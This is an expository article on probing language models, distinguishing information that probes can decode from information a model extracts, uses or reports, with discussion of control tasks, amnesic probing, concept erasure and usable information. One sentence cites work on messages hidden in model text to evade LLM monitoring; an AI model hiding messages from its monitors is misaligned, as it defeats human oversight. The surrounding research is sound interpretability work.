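# Information that probes can decode from a language model and information the model can act on

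## What it can mean to say that a model has a piece of information

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input or output. Researchers widely use probes on language models, the programs behind chatbots, to find out what information a model works with as it produces text. A probe often recovers a fact that the model gets wrong in its answer. People then say that the model "has" or "knows" the information but fails to show it. This may be true, but "has" can mean several things here, and evidence that a model has information in one sense is not always evidence that it has it in another.

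Three-digit addition is a simple example. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave sums such as "327+471" to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and recorded its internal activity at the equals sign, just before it produced an answer. They chose 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct total. The better probes were right more than 90% of the time when they used activity from late in the model's computation. Even if all their mistakes were on sums that the model got wrong, they were still right on about four in five of those sums.

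Sun and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that the probe picked up the two numbers in the question and added them itself. They found that probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 of 26, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. Probes for the total were accurate only in much later layers, so the model seems to do some of the addition in between. They cautiously suggest that the late layers hold partial, noisy information about the total, which a probe learns to clean up but the model's output step may not fully decode.

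They also tried to use the information to correct the model's errors. In a set of word problems, a probe-based detector correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, and the researchers prompted the model to redo each one. Even with the most successful prompts, the model corrected only 11.8% of the steps that the detector had flagged. This does not directly test whether the model can access the information, since the model may have repeated the same faulty calculation.

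### From text to answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Gemma makes each digit its own token. Each token position gets a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model updates in a series of layers. This running vector is called the residual stream. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions, and an MLP block, a small network that works on one position at a time. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, describes how both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. After the last layer, an output map turns the final position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

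The order of these steps limits what information each part of the model can access. A head in layer 10 cannot read what layer 20 computes at any position, and no head can read from tokens to its right. If a fact first appears in layer 20, only the remaining layers can use it to predict the next token. It can reach an earlier layer only through a token the model has already generated.

### How researchers train a probe

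To train a probe, researchers keep the model's weights fixed, run the model on many inputs with known labels, and save the activation vector x from a chosen layer and position. A probe for digits can consist of ten weight vectors, one per digit, and it predicts the digit i for which the product w<sub>i</sub>·x is largest. Training adjusts the probe's weights to fit one part of the data (70% in the addition experiment), and researchers judge the probe by its accuracy on the rest. Such a probe is called linear because it only takes weighted sums of the activations.

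A probe for a yes-or-no property needs only one weight vector. Researchers often report its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so a probe can have an AUROC of 1 even when all its scores fall on the "yes" side of the threshold.

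A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. The simplest probe in the addition experiment rounded a single weighted sum to the nearest whole number, which assumes that the digits lie in order along a line. It did badly in every layer. In Gemma's late layers the digits lie roughly in a circle, and a probe that measured an angle did about as well as far larger ones. The choice of label can matter as much. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a model that Li and colleagues had trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white with 62% to 75% accuracy. When the experimenters relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

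Powerful probes have the opposite problem, because they can learn a task from the labels alone. One safeguard is to measure selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a matched task with random labels.

### Removing, steering and patching

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. To find out whether the model depends on the information a probe decodes, researchers edit the activations during a run and observe what changes. They can remove a direction v (a vector of length 1) from an activation x by subtracting the part of x that lies along v, which gives x − (x·v)v. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of some vector to x, commonly the average activation on inputs that have a property minus the average on inputs that lack it. They can also use patching, which takes an activation from a run on one input and inserts it at the same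 place in a run on another.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a good result from Othello. Experimenters added a vector that flipped one tile from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. An edit like this tests whether the behaviour changes in the way the experimenters predicted, not just whether the model breaks.

An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. Yetman points out that a behaviour can have two causes, each sufficient by itself, so removing one changes nothing even though both were at work. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that when researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the model partly compensate for the loss. Editing one site at a time can also miss effects that depend on two sites together. *What Can Activation Patching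 Actually Establish?* (2026) reports 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of them, the expected interaction between two sites was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both at once.

Even when removing information from a vector changes a model's behaviour, the model may not have relied on that information, because the vector carries information about many properties and the edit may have disrupted others. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) imagines an edit that removes information about whether a noun is singular or plural. Afterwards, a model that had favoured the correct verb form rates the singular and plural forms about equally likely. This could happen because the model relied on the noun's number, or because the edit scrambled its analysis of the whole sentence. Harding therefore requires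 that probes for the other properties give nearly the same predictions after the edit as before.

### Four claims

A piece of information is *decodable* if some outside probe can recover it from the activations. This condition is easy to meet. The numbers 327 and 471 determine their sum, so any vector from which a probe could recover both numbers already contains, in the mathematical sense, full information about the sum. The early and late layers of Gemma differ in how easily a simple function can extract the sum. The model may also make no use of a decodable fact. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

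Information is *extractable by a component* if that part of the model could, with suitable weights, compute a function that recovers it. (Usable information, a measure that counts only what a chosen family of functions can recover, formalizes this idea.) The component has to be named because one component may easily recover information that another cannot. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of an object in a form that needs much further processing, and compares it to an encrypted file, which is informative only to someone with the key. In the addition case, the output map could in principle extract the information the probe did, because a probe made of ten weight vectors has the same form as the output map restricted to the ten digits. The output map's actual weights, however, also have to work for every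 other token the model prints.

A model *uses* information if changing that information inside the model changes what the model does. The probe results on addition don't show whether the model uses what the probes decode, and in other cases much of what probes can decode is not used. *The Objective Decides* (2026) studied a model that predicts the motion of physical systems. A probe could recover a conserved quantity almost perfectly from a direction in the model's activations, but the model did not use that information. When the training objective rewarded predictions that conserved the quantity, the same direction began to affect the model's predictions. In language models, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that probes could predict whether an answer was correct from activations at places in the model where steering or patching had no effect.

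Information is *reportable* if the model can state it when asked, and can do so because the information is there. This excludes lucky guesses and answers that the model works out from the prompt. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computation, treats a model's failure to report on a given place as uninformative if a linear probe finds nothing there. A refusal also doesn't show that a model is unable to report. The experimenters altered a layer and asked the models to name it, and the models declined in 967 of 1,184 trials.

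A fact can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Suppose a model reads the two addresses on a parcel and prints "form" if the parcel needs a customs form and "none" if it doesn't. All parcels start and end in Canada or Japan. The residual stream at the last position holds a number a for the sender, +1 for Canada and −1 for Japan, and a number b for the recipient on the same scale. A parcel crosses a border, and so needs a form, exactly when a times b is −1. A probe that can multiply will decode this correctly every time. The output map cannot extract it, because it can only take weighted sums of a and b, and every such sum has an AUROC of 0.5 if the four combinations of sender and recipient country are equally common.

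Suppose an MLP block now computes the product and writes it to the stream as a third number, c. The output map could read c, but if training left its weight on c at zero, the model might still print "form" for every parcel. The fact is then extractable but unused, and a researcher who flips c sees no change. If c has a suitable weight instead, the model prints the right word, and flipping c changes that word. Then a user asks, "Did that parcel cross a border?" If no attention head carries c to the position where the model replies, the model might print "no" every time, although it used the fact a moment earlier. It might also recompute the right reply from the addresses. Flipping c would then not change the reply, so the reply would be true but would not be a report of c.

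*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) quantifies part of this. Let V be the true answer, H the model's internal state and Y the answer it gives. The available information is the mutual information I(V;H), the amount by which learning H reduces uncertainty about V, and the used information is I(V;Y). The ratio of used to available information, the "routing efficiency", lies between 0 and 1, because the model computes Y from H and no computation can add information about V that its input lacked. The parcel model that prints "form" for everything has an efficiency of 0 whether its output map cannot extract the fact or merely ignores it, so the ratio shows that information is lost but not where. "Used" also has a weaker meaning here, since I(V;Y) measures a correlation between truth and answer and involves no intervention.

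A model may lose information as late as its final choice of answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always picks class zero, although the logit for the other class determines the right answer exactly. Comparing a trained probe with the model's printed answers would not show that the information reached the logits, because the probe's decision rule was fitted and no such rule was fitted to the logits.

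### Representation, exploitability and the brain

Philosophers encounter these distinctions when they ask what makes part of a system a representation. Harding proposes three criteria, each with a test. The activations must carry *information* about a property, which a successful probe shows. The system must *use* that information for its task, so removing only that information should make the output worse. And it must be possible for the activations to *misrepresent* the property. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the suspicion was right.

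Yetman keeps the information criterion and adds a separate condition, *exploitability*, which requires that the system can adjust its behaviour to the information in a way that fits the information's content. A map of Toronto is exploitable by someone who can navigate with it, but not by someone who can only use it to mop up milk. Yetman also requires that exploiting the information enables robust behaviour and that the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. He drops misrepresentation as a condition because even a perfectly accurate map reliably leads its owner to the wrong place if they always hold it upside down. This objection matters for the addition case, where a wrong answer might come from a wrong internal state or from misreading a correct one.

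Yetman accepts that a probe can extract information that later layers could not, and proposes keeping probes small, since a deep network can learn anything that a small one can. But even if the whole network could learn the probe's function, the component that needs the information may not be able to extract it. Few parts of the network may be left to run after the probed layer, or those parts may sit at a position the information never reaches.

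Neuroscientists have run into the same problem with brain scans. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes what an experimenter can decode from what the rest of the cortex can receive. It cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which a decoder could identify the shape a person was looking at from activity in several brain areas, but the decoder's mistakes tended to match the person's own in only one of those areas.

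## Parts of speech: what a high probe score shows

Researchers ran into the same problem in the late 2010s, when they began to probe language models for grammar. They often tested for part of speech, the grammatical category of a word in its sentence, such as noun, verb or determiner ("the", "a"). Two of the models they probed were ELMo and BERT, both small by current standards. ELMo reads a sentence in both directions with recurrent networks, which process one word after another, and gives each word a vector that depends on its context. BERT, an early transformer, learned to fill in masked words. Probes named the part of speech correctly for about 97% of words from ELMo's vectors and about 90% from BERT's, but this accuracy didn't establish that the models used the information. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the debate that followed and points out that many of the old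 criticisms also apply to current linear probes and to sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a sum of a few learned features without using labels.

### Random labels for words

A word's vector usually reveals which word it is, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe can therefore score well by memorizing the tag each word had in the training data. More generally, if the vectors preserve everything about the input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of the input, including one the model never computes.

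Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorizing a tag for each word. They randomly assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, roughly matching the tags' frequencies in real text. The word kept its tag in every context, so if "dog" drew the tag for past-tense verbs, the probe had to label every occurrence of "dog" as a past-tense verb. The random tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. It has to guess the tags of words that were missing from its training data.

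Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences, and got these percentages (selectivity is the gap between the two accuracies):

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

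The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so most of its extra capacity went into memorizing. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on real tags and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help (selectivity was 4.1).

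The larger probe also introduced errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged the word ending in "-s" as a plural name, which the linear probe did less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected "name" and "looks plural" separately and combined them. If so, the error reflects how the probe works rather than anything about ELMo.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The higher accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. A likely explanation is that the probe took advantage of word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input. Probes on an untrained recurrent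 network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on the trained second layer, with a selectivity of only 20.6.

Critics soon questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it lacks the ambiguity of real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model simply memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the probe gets the word identities it needs from the model's vectors and the score therefore depends on both.

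Some researchers therefore proposed other measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that memorizes many answers scores badly. Other researchers built probes with the same form as a component of the model.

Control tasks are still in use, often with different random labels. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) probed the features of a sparse autoencoder and found 88% accuracy on real tags and 54% on random ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could exploit position as a shortcut. Selectivity can even be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling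 Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found this for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Depth depends mostly on context, so memorized random labels were easier to decode than the true ones. The model may still encode depth, since selectivity rose steadily as the model trained. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that such a control has little purpose for its own probes, because no test word appears in their training data.

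### Information a task does not need

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is decodable. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks also carry information that their training task gives them no reason to use. The task was natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept only the pairs in a large dataset whose main verbs were both in the past tense, about 70,000 pairs, so that tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart. They trained one group of networks on these pairs and another on equally many pairs of mixed tense, then probed both groups for tense on separate sentences. The probe's training and test data had different key words, so memorizing words would not have helped the probe.

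The two groups scored almost the same. In one design, a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results were similar when the researchers instead held constant the grammatical number of the subject (78.8% and 79.5%) or of the object (75.5% and 76.1%).

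Much of the information was already in the networks' initial word vectors, which came from earlier training on other text. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, Ravichander and colleagues started the same kind of network from random word vectors, and the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe's score may therefore reflect an earlier stage of training more than the task under study. Networks that started from random vectors still encoded some information about tense, since probes scored around 63% on them whether or not tense varied in their training data.

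They also built an artificial task in which a network decides whether two strings begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it didn't affect the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training evidently doesn't remove all irrelevant information when a network has the capacity to keep it. However, these were small networks from before transformers became standard, and the experiments don't show how much irrelevant information a current model carries.

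### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used probes to find out what BERT needs for predicting words. The idea is to remove whatever the probe reads and see whether the predictions get worse. Removing a single direction is not enough, because other directions may carry the same information, so the procedure repeats:

1. Record the model's vectors for many words and train a linear probe to predict part of speech.
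2. Remove from every vector all the directions that the probe uses, one for each category, so that this probe can no longer distinguish anything.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Stop when a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the commonest category.
4. Pass the edited vectors to the rest of the model and measure how often it now predicts the right word.

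This repeated removal is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Because removing any information this way damages the vectors, Elazar and colleagues compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. If the random removal did as much harm, they concluded that they had no evidence that the model used the part-of-speech information. They also attached the correct part of speech to each edited vector and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovered, the missing labels were enough to explain the loss.

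In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The researchers then edited its last layer, just before the output step. To remove 12 coarse parts of speech, they removed 264 directions, which lowered accuracy to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing a finer set of 45 tags required removing 585 directions and lowered accuracy to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% for the random control. Adding the correct labels back raised accuracy to 97.3% for the coarse tags and 92.7% for the fine ones. When the word was masked and BERT had to predict it from context, accuracy started at 57.0% and fell to 33.3% without the coarse tags, compared with 54.6% for the random control.

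Accuracy fell mainly on grammatical words. When the word was masked, accuracy dropped from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT began to predict content words in place of grammatical ones, such as "rotate" for "and". This makes sense because knowing that the masked word is a determiner leaves only a handful of candidates in English, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

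By contrast, removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer slightly raised word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Yet a probe could use that information to identify whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and in the masked setting, removing them from middle layers did reduce accuracy somewhat.

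Information may also matter most at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to decode. When the word was masked, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last one, although probes could read it accurately only in the later layers.

Elazar and colleagues also compared six linguistic properties and found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property for word prediction (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in size, with p = 0.87). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because six cases are very few and raw accuracies are hard to compare across properties. The probe for named entities was right 93.5% of the time, but always guessing the most common label would have been right 86.1% of the time. Ranking the probes by their gain over such guessing gives a rank correlation of about 0.77 from the same published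 figures. The measure of importance is also a problem, because ranking the properties by the loss in word prediction gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, from 738 for syntactic relations down to 22 for the ends of phrases. Elazar and colleagues themselves decline to rank the properties for this kind of reason. The phrase boundaries support their conclusion better, because the probe scored well on them and word prediction showed no loss when they were removed.

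*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared language models whose further training was augmented in different ways, each aimed at particular parts of speech. Augmentation for all parts of speech produced the clearest extra rise in how well probes could decode them. Augmentation for verbs alone gave the most consistent gains on later tasks, without a comparable rise in probe scores.

### Does removal remove the right thing?

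All this assumes that the directions a probe uses belong to the property it predicts. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may also use features that are merely correlated with the property, even when the property's own features allow perfect accuracy. This can happen when the correlated features help the probe separate borderline cases more widely.

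Suppose a vector holds two numbers, n and m, each either +1 or −1. n is +1 for nouns and −1 for other words, and m carries something else the model needs. If n and m often agree in the borderline cases, the probe may learn a slanted direction such as (0.8, 0.6), although n alone would be enough. Removing that direction leaves only 0.8m − 0.6n. This takes a different value for each of the four combinations of n and m, so n is still recoverable, but any later step that uses m now gets a mixture of m and n. A second round of removal eliminates the remaining quantity, so both n and m are lost. Kumar and colleagues name amnesic probing as a method with this weakness.

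*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the BERT experiment and found a smaller effect for part of speech, which held up only for the coarse tags. For those tags, accuracy was 73.0%, against 90.2% for the random control. For the 45 fine tags, INLP now needed 765 projections on vectors of only 768 numbers. Accuracy fell to 14.6%, but the random control fell further, to 4.9%.

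They then tried a gentler method, mean projection. For each category, it subtracts the average vector of all other words from the average vector of words in that category. It then removes the resulting directions in one step, 45 for the fine tags and 12 for the coarse ones. Accuracy fell to 65.4% for the fine tags and 86.9% for the coarse ones, but stayed near 94% in the random controls. BERT therefore seems to use part of speech, but removing the coarse tags lowered accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 32 in the original experiment. The losses were again largest for grammatical words. These figures come from single runs, though the researchers saw similar results when they repeated some of them.

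They got similar results with LEACE, a removal method with a mathematical guarantee. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every category has the same average vector. A linear score's average over a category equals the score of the category's average vector, so if those vectors are all the same, no linear score differs on average between categories. Of the linear edits that make the average vectors equal, LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear.

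Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both parts of the objection directly. They studied how BERT fills in a masked verb after a phrase like "the boy with the keys", where the verb must agree with "boy", not the distracting "keys". They edited the number of the subject and checked the result with separate validation probes, trained on other data in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent, so that the probes would not confuse them.

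*Completeness* measures how close the validation probe's output comes to the goal of the edit. If the edit is meant to erase the subject's number, the probe should give singular and plural equal probability. If it is meant to flip the number, the probe should be certain of the opposite value. A second score, which they call selectivity in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, measures how little the probe's output changes for the other noun. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. At their best settings in BERT's last layer, four of the six methods scored as follows:

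| Method | Completeness | Other noun preserved | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear, erases) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear, erases) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (linear, flips) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear, flips) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The objection is largely right about erasing. Both erasing methods scored poorly on completeness, and no method was both complete and harmless. But AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as INLP and pushes each vector to the opposite side of their boundaries, changed the subject's number completely and had the largest effect on behaviour. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and at most settings AlterRep made it choose wrongly almost every time.

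Canby and colleagues think the problem is the idea of erasing a property. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so a vector with number erased may be unlike any that the model normally produces or the validation probe was trained on. This also makes the low completeness scores ambiguous. A validation probe may return unequal probabilities because the information is still there or because the vector is unfamiliar.

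The best kind of edit depended on the layer. Nonlinear edits, which adjust a vector step by step until a multilayer probe classifies it as the opposite grammatical number, were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and the linear AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Information in the last layer must be in a form that the output map can use through weighted sums, but earlier layers don't have this constraint. Lee and colleagues warn that the main mathematical arguments for linear representations cover only the last layer. An experimenter who removes linear information from a middle layer and sees no effect may therefore have left a usable nonlinear version behind. The study covered one small model and grammatical number, so its scores do not carry over directly to part of speech.

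Researchers still disagree about how to check that a removal worked. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed directions associated with the language of a text from several current models. Probes trained before the edit mostly failed afterwards, but new probes trained on the edited vectors could still tell the languages apart. In three of the models, removing directions chosen without any language labels also made the old probes much less accurate. These results favour retraining the probe after every edit, as Elazar and colleagues did. Canby and colleagues deliberately do not retrain their validation probes, because the model's later layers are not retrained either. A new probe may recover information in a form that those layers cannot use.

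## Syntax trees: what an attention head could extract

The usual mathematical definition of information doesn't depend on whether a model's later layers could extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a definition that takes into account what is extracting the information. Other researchers then used this definition to estimate how much of a sentence's grammatical structure an attention head could extract.

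### Mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable in bits. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). This is one bit for a fair coin and two bits for a choice among four equally likely options. H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains after learning X. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

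The data-processing inequality states that I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t. Processing X can lose information about Y but can never add any.

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves that they contain exactly as much if no two sentences produce the same vectors, because one could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. The same would be true if BERT gave each sentence a unique serial number, so mutual information can't explain why BERT's vectors are more useful than serial numbers.

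The same paper used neural networks to estimate how much BERT's vectors reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared them with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's estimate was lower in six of the languages. The true mutual information could not be lower, because BERT's vector for a word also determines which word it is. The probes had too little data to learn the best function, so the estimates partly reflected how easy the information was to extract. The paper called for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

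### Usable information

Xu and colleagues start with a set of functions V, which they call a predictive family. Each function f in V takes a value x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible y. Its penalty is −log₂ f[x](y) for the y that turns out to be correct, so it pays nothing for a confident right answer and one bit for a probability of one half. The V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that any function in V can achieve:

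H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) = inf<sub>f∈V</sub> E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the lowest average penalty without access to X. V-information, or usable information, is the reduction that X makes possible:

I<sub>V</sub>(X→Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X)

The family V must include functions that ignore X, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

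For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. Let y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The parcel example is also a case of XOR, since the parcel needs a customs form when its two countries differ. Together, the two flips determine y, so they have one bit of mutual information with it.

Now let V contain only linear probes, which compute a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and convert it to the probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>) that y is 1. When y is 1, the two possible scores are w₁ + b and w₂ + b. When y is 0, they are b and w₁ + w₂ + b. Both pairs have the same average, so any weights that raise the score for a case where y is 1 also raise it for a case where y is 0. Because the penalty for confident mistakes outweighs the gain from confident right answers, the probe does best by always giving a probability of one half. Its average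 penalty is then one bit, the same as without x₁ and x₂, so the V-information is zero.

Suppose the next layer computes c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Then c equals y for all four inputs. A linear probe on c can bring its average penalty as close to zero as desired by using larger weights, so c has one bit of V-information about y for linear probes. The mutual information with y is still one bit. A probe with a small hidden layer gains nothing from c, since it could already compute the XOR from x₁ and x₂.

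Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message has the same effect. It doesn't change the mutual information between the message and its topic, but it greatly increases how much of that information a text classifier can use. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) generalizes V-information to study messages hidden in a language model's text, which one model may be able to decode and another may not.

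Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Cryptographers assume that some functions h are quick to compute but impractical to reverse. If V contains every function that is quick to compute, X provides a lot of usable information about h(X), but h(X) provides little about X.

Another advantage is that researchers can estimate V-information from limited data with a known margin of error. Suppose the natural logarithms of the probabilities always lie between −B and B, and measure information in the corresponding units. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples differs from the true value by at most

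4R<sub>N</sub> + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N)

R<sub>N</sub>, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise in N examples. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the margin requires about four times as much data. Large families need more data because they fit noise more easily. The guarantee applies to the best-fitting function in V, which training may not find.

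Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also study information for observers with limited computing power. They point to AlphaZero, which learned board games from the rules and by playing against itself. Classical theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because a short program describes the whole process. Their measure, epiplexity, counts the structure that a limited observer can learn from data and excludes what looks random to that observer. Using it doesn't require choosing a property to predict, so it is useful for selecting training data but less suited to testing whether a model has a particular fact.

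### Probing as an estimate of usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, pointed out that ordinary probing already estimates V-information. V is the set of functions the probe can represent, and training searches V for the function with the lowest penalty. They regard the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

They used this approach to measure how much of the first ELMo layer's apparent lead on parts of speech came from word identity. They gave their linear probes ELMo's context-free word vectors as well as the vectors from the layer under study, and measured only what the layer added. The first layer's lead on coarse part-of-speech tags fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of it came from information already in the word vectors.

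Researchers still have to choose V, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, distinguish four principles for doing so:

- The linearity principle recommends linear probes, because they match what a network's final layer can use.
- The maximum information principle recommends whatever probe extracts the most, in order to estimate mutual information. The difficulty is that the data-processing inequality already gives the answer: the vectors contain what the sentence contains.
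- The easy-extraction principle recommends the simplest probe that still performs well. Hewitt and Liang's case for selectivity belongs here, as do methods that count how much training data a probe needs.
- The architectural bottleneck principle recommends a probe with the same architecture as a component of the model, in order to measure how much that component could extract.

Pimentel and colleagues favour the architectural bottleneck principle because researchers can't judge what a model can use from a probe's simplicity alone. A linear probe may be too weak to represent an MLP block, and a small nonlinear probe may still compute something that an attention head cannot. Under this principle, the final output map calls for a linear probe, like the one for the digits of a sum. For a very powerful component, the principle comes close to the maximum information principle.

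### A probe built like an attention head

Pimentel and colleagues applied their principle to syntax. A dependency tree links every word in a sentence, except the root, to the word it depends on. In "greed can blind love", the root is "blind", and "greed" and "love" depend on it as its subject and object. A transformer has to combine information from several words to find such links, and only its attention heads do this.

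An attention head gives each pair of words i and j a score, α<sub>ij</sub> = (Kr<sub>i</sub>)·(Qr<sub>j</sub>). Here r<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>j</sub> are the words' vectors, and K and Q are matrices that the model learns in training. The head then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 for each word i:

w<sub>ij</sub> = e<sup>α<sub>ij</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j′</sub> e<sup>α<sub>ij′</sub></sup>

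In a working model, these weights determine how much information the head moves between words. The attentional probe calculates its weights in the same way, but researchers train its K and Q to predict dependency trees. To get a tree's probability, the probe multiplies the weights of all the tree's links and divides by the sum of these products over every possible tree. A sentence of 15 words, the average for the English data, has 15<sup>14</sup> possible trees, or about 29 million billion, but the matrix-tree theorem gives the sum without listing them.

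The researchers froze three models, multilingual BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and trained probes on each layer using sentences that linguists had annotated. They also estimated the total information about the tree in an English sentence, using a larger neural network that they tuned over 50 random configurations. The best layers gave these results:

| Model | Layer | Extractable by the probe (bits) | Estimated total (bits) | Share |
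|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 90% |
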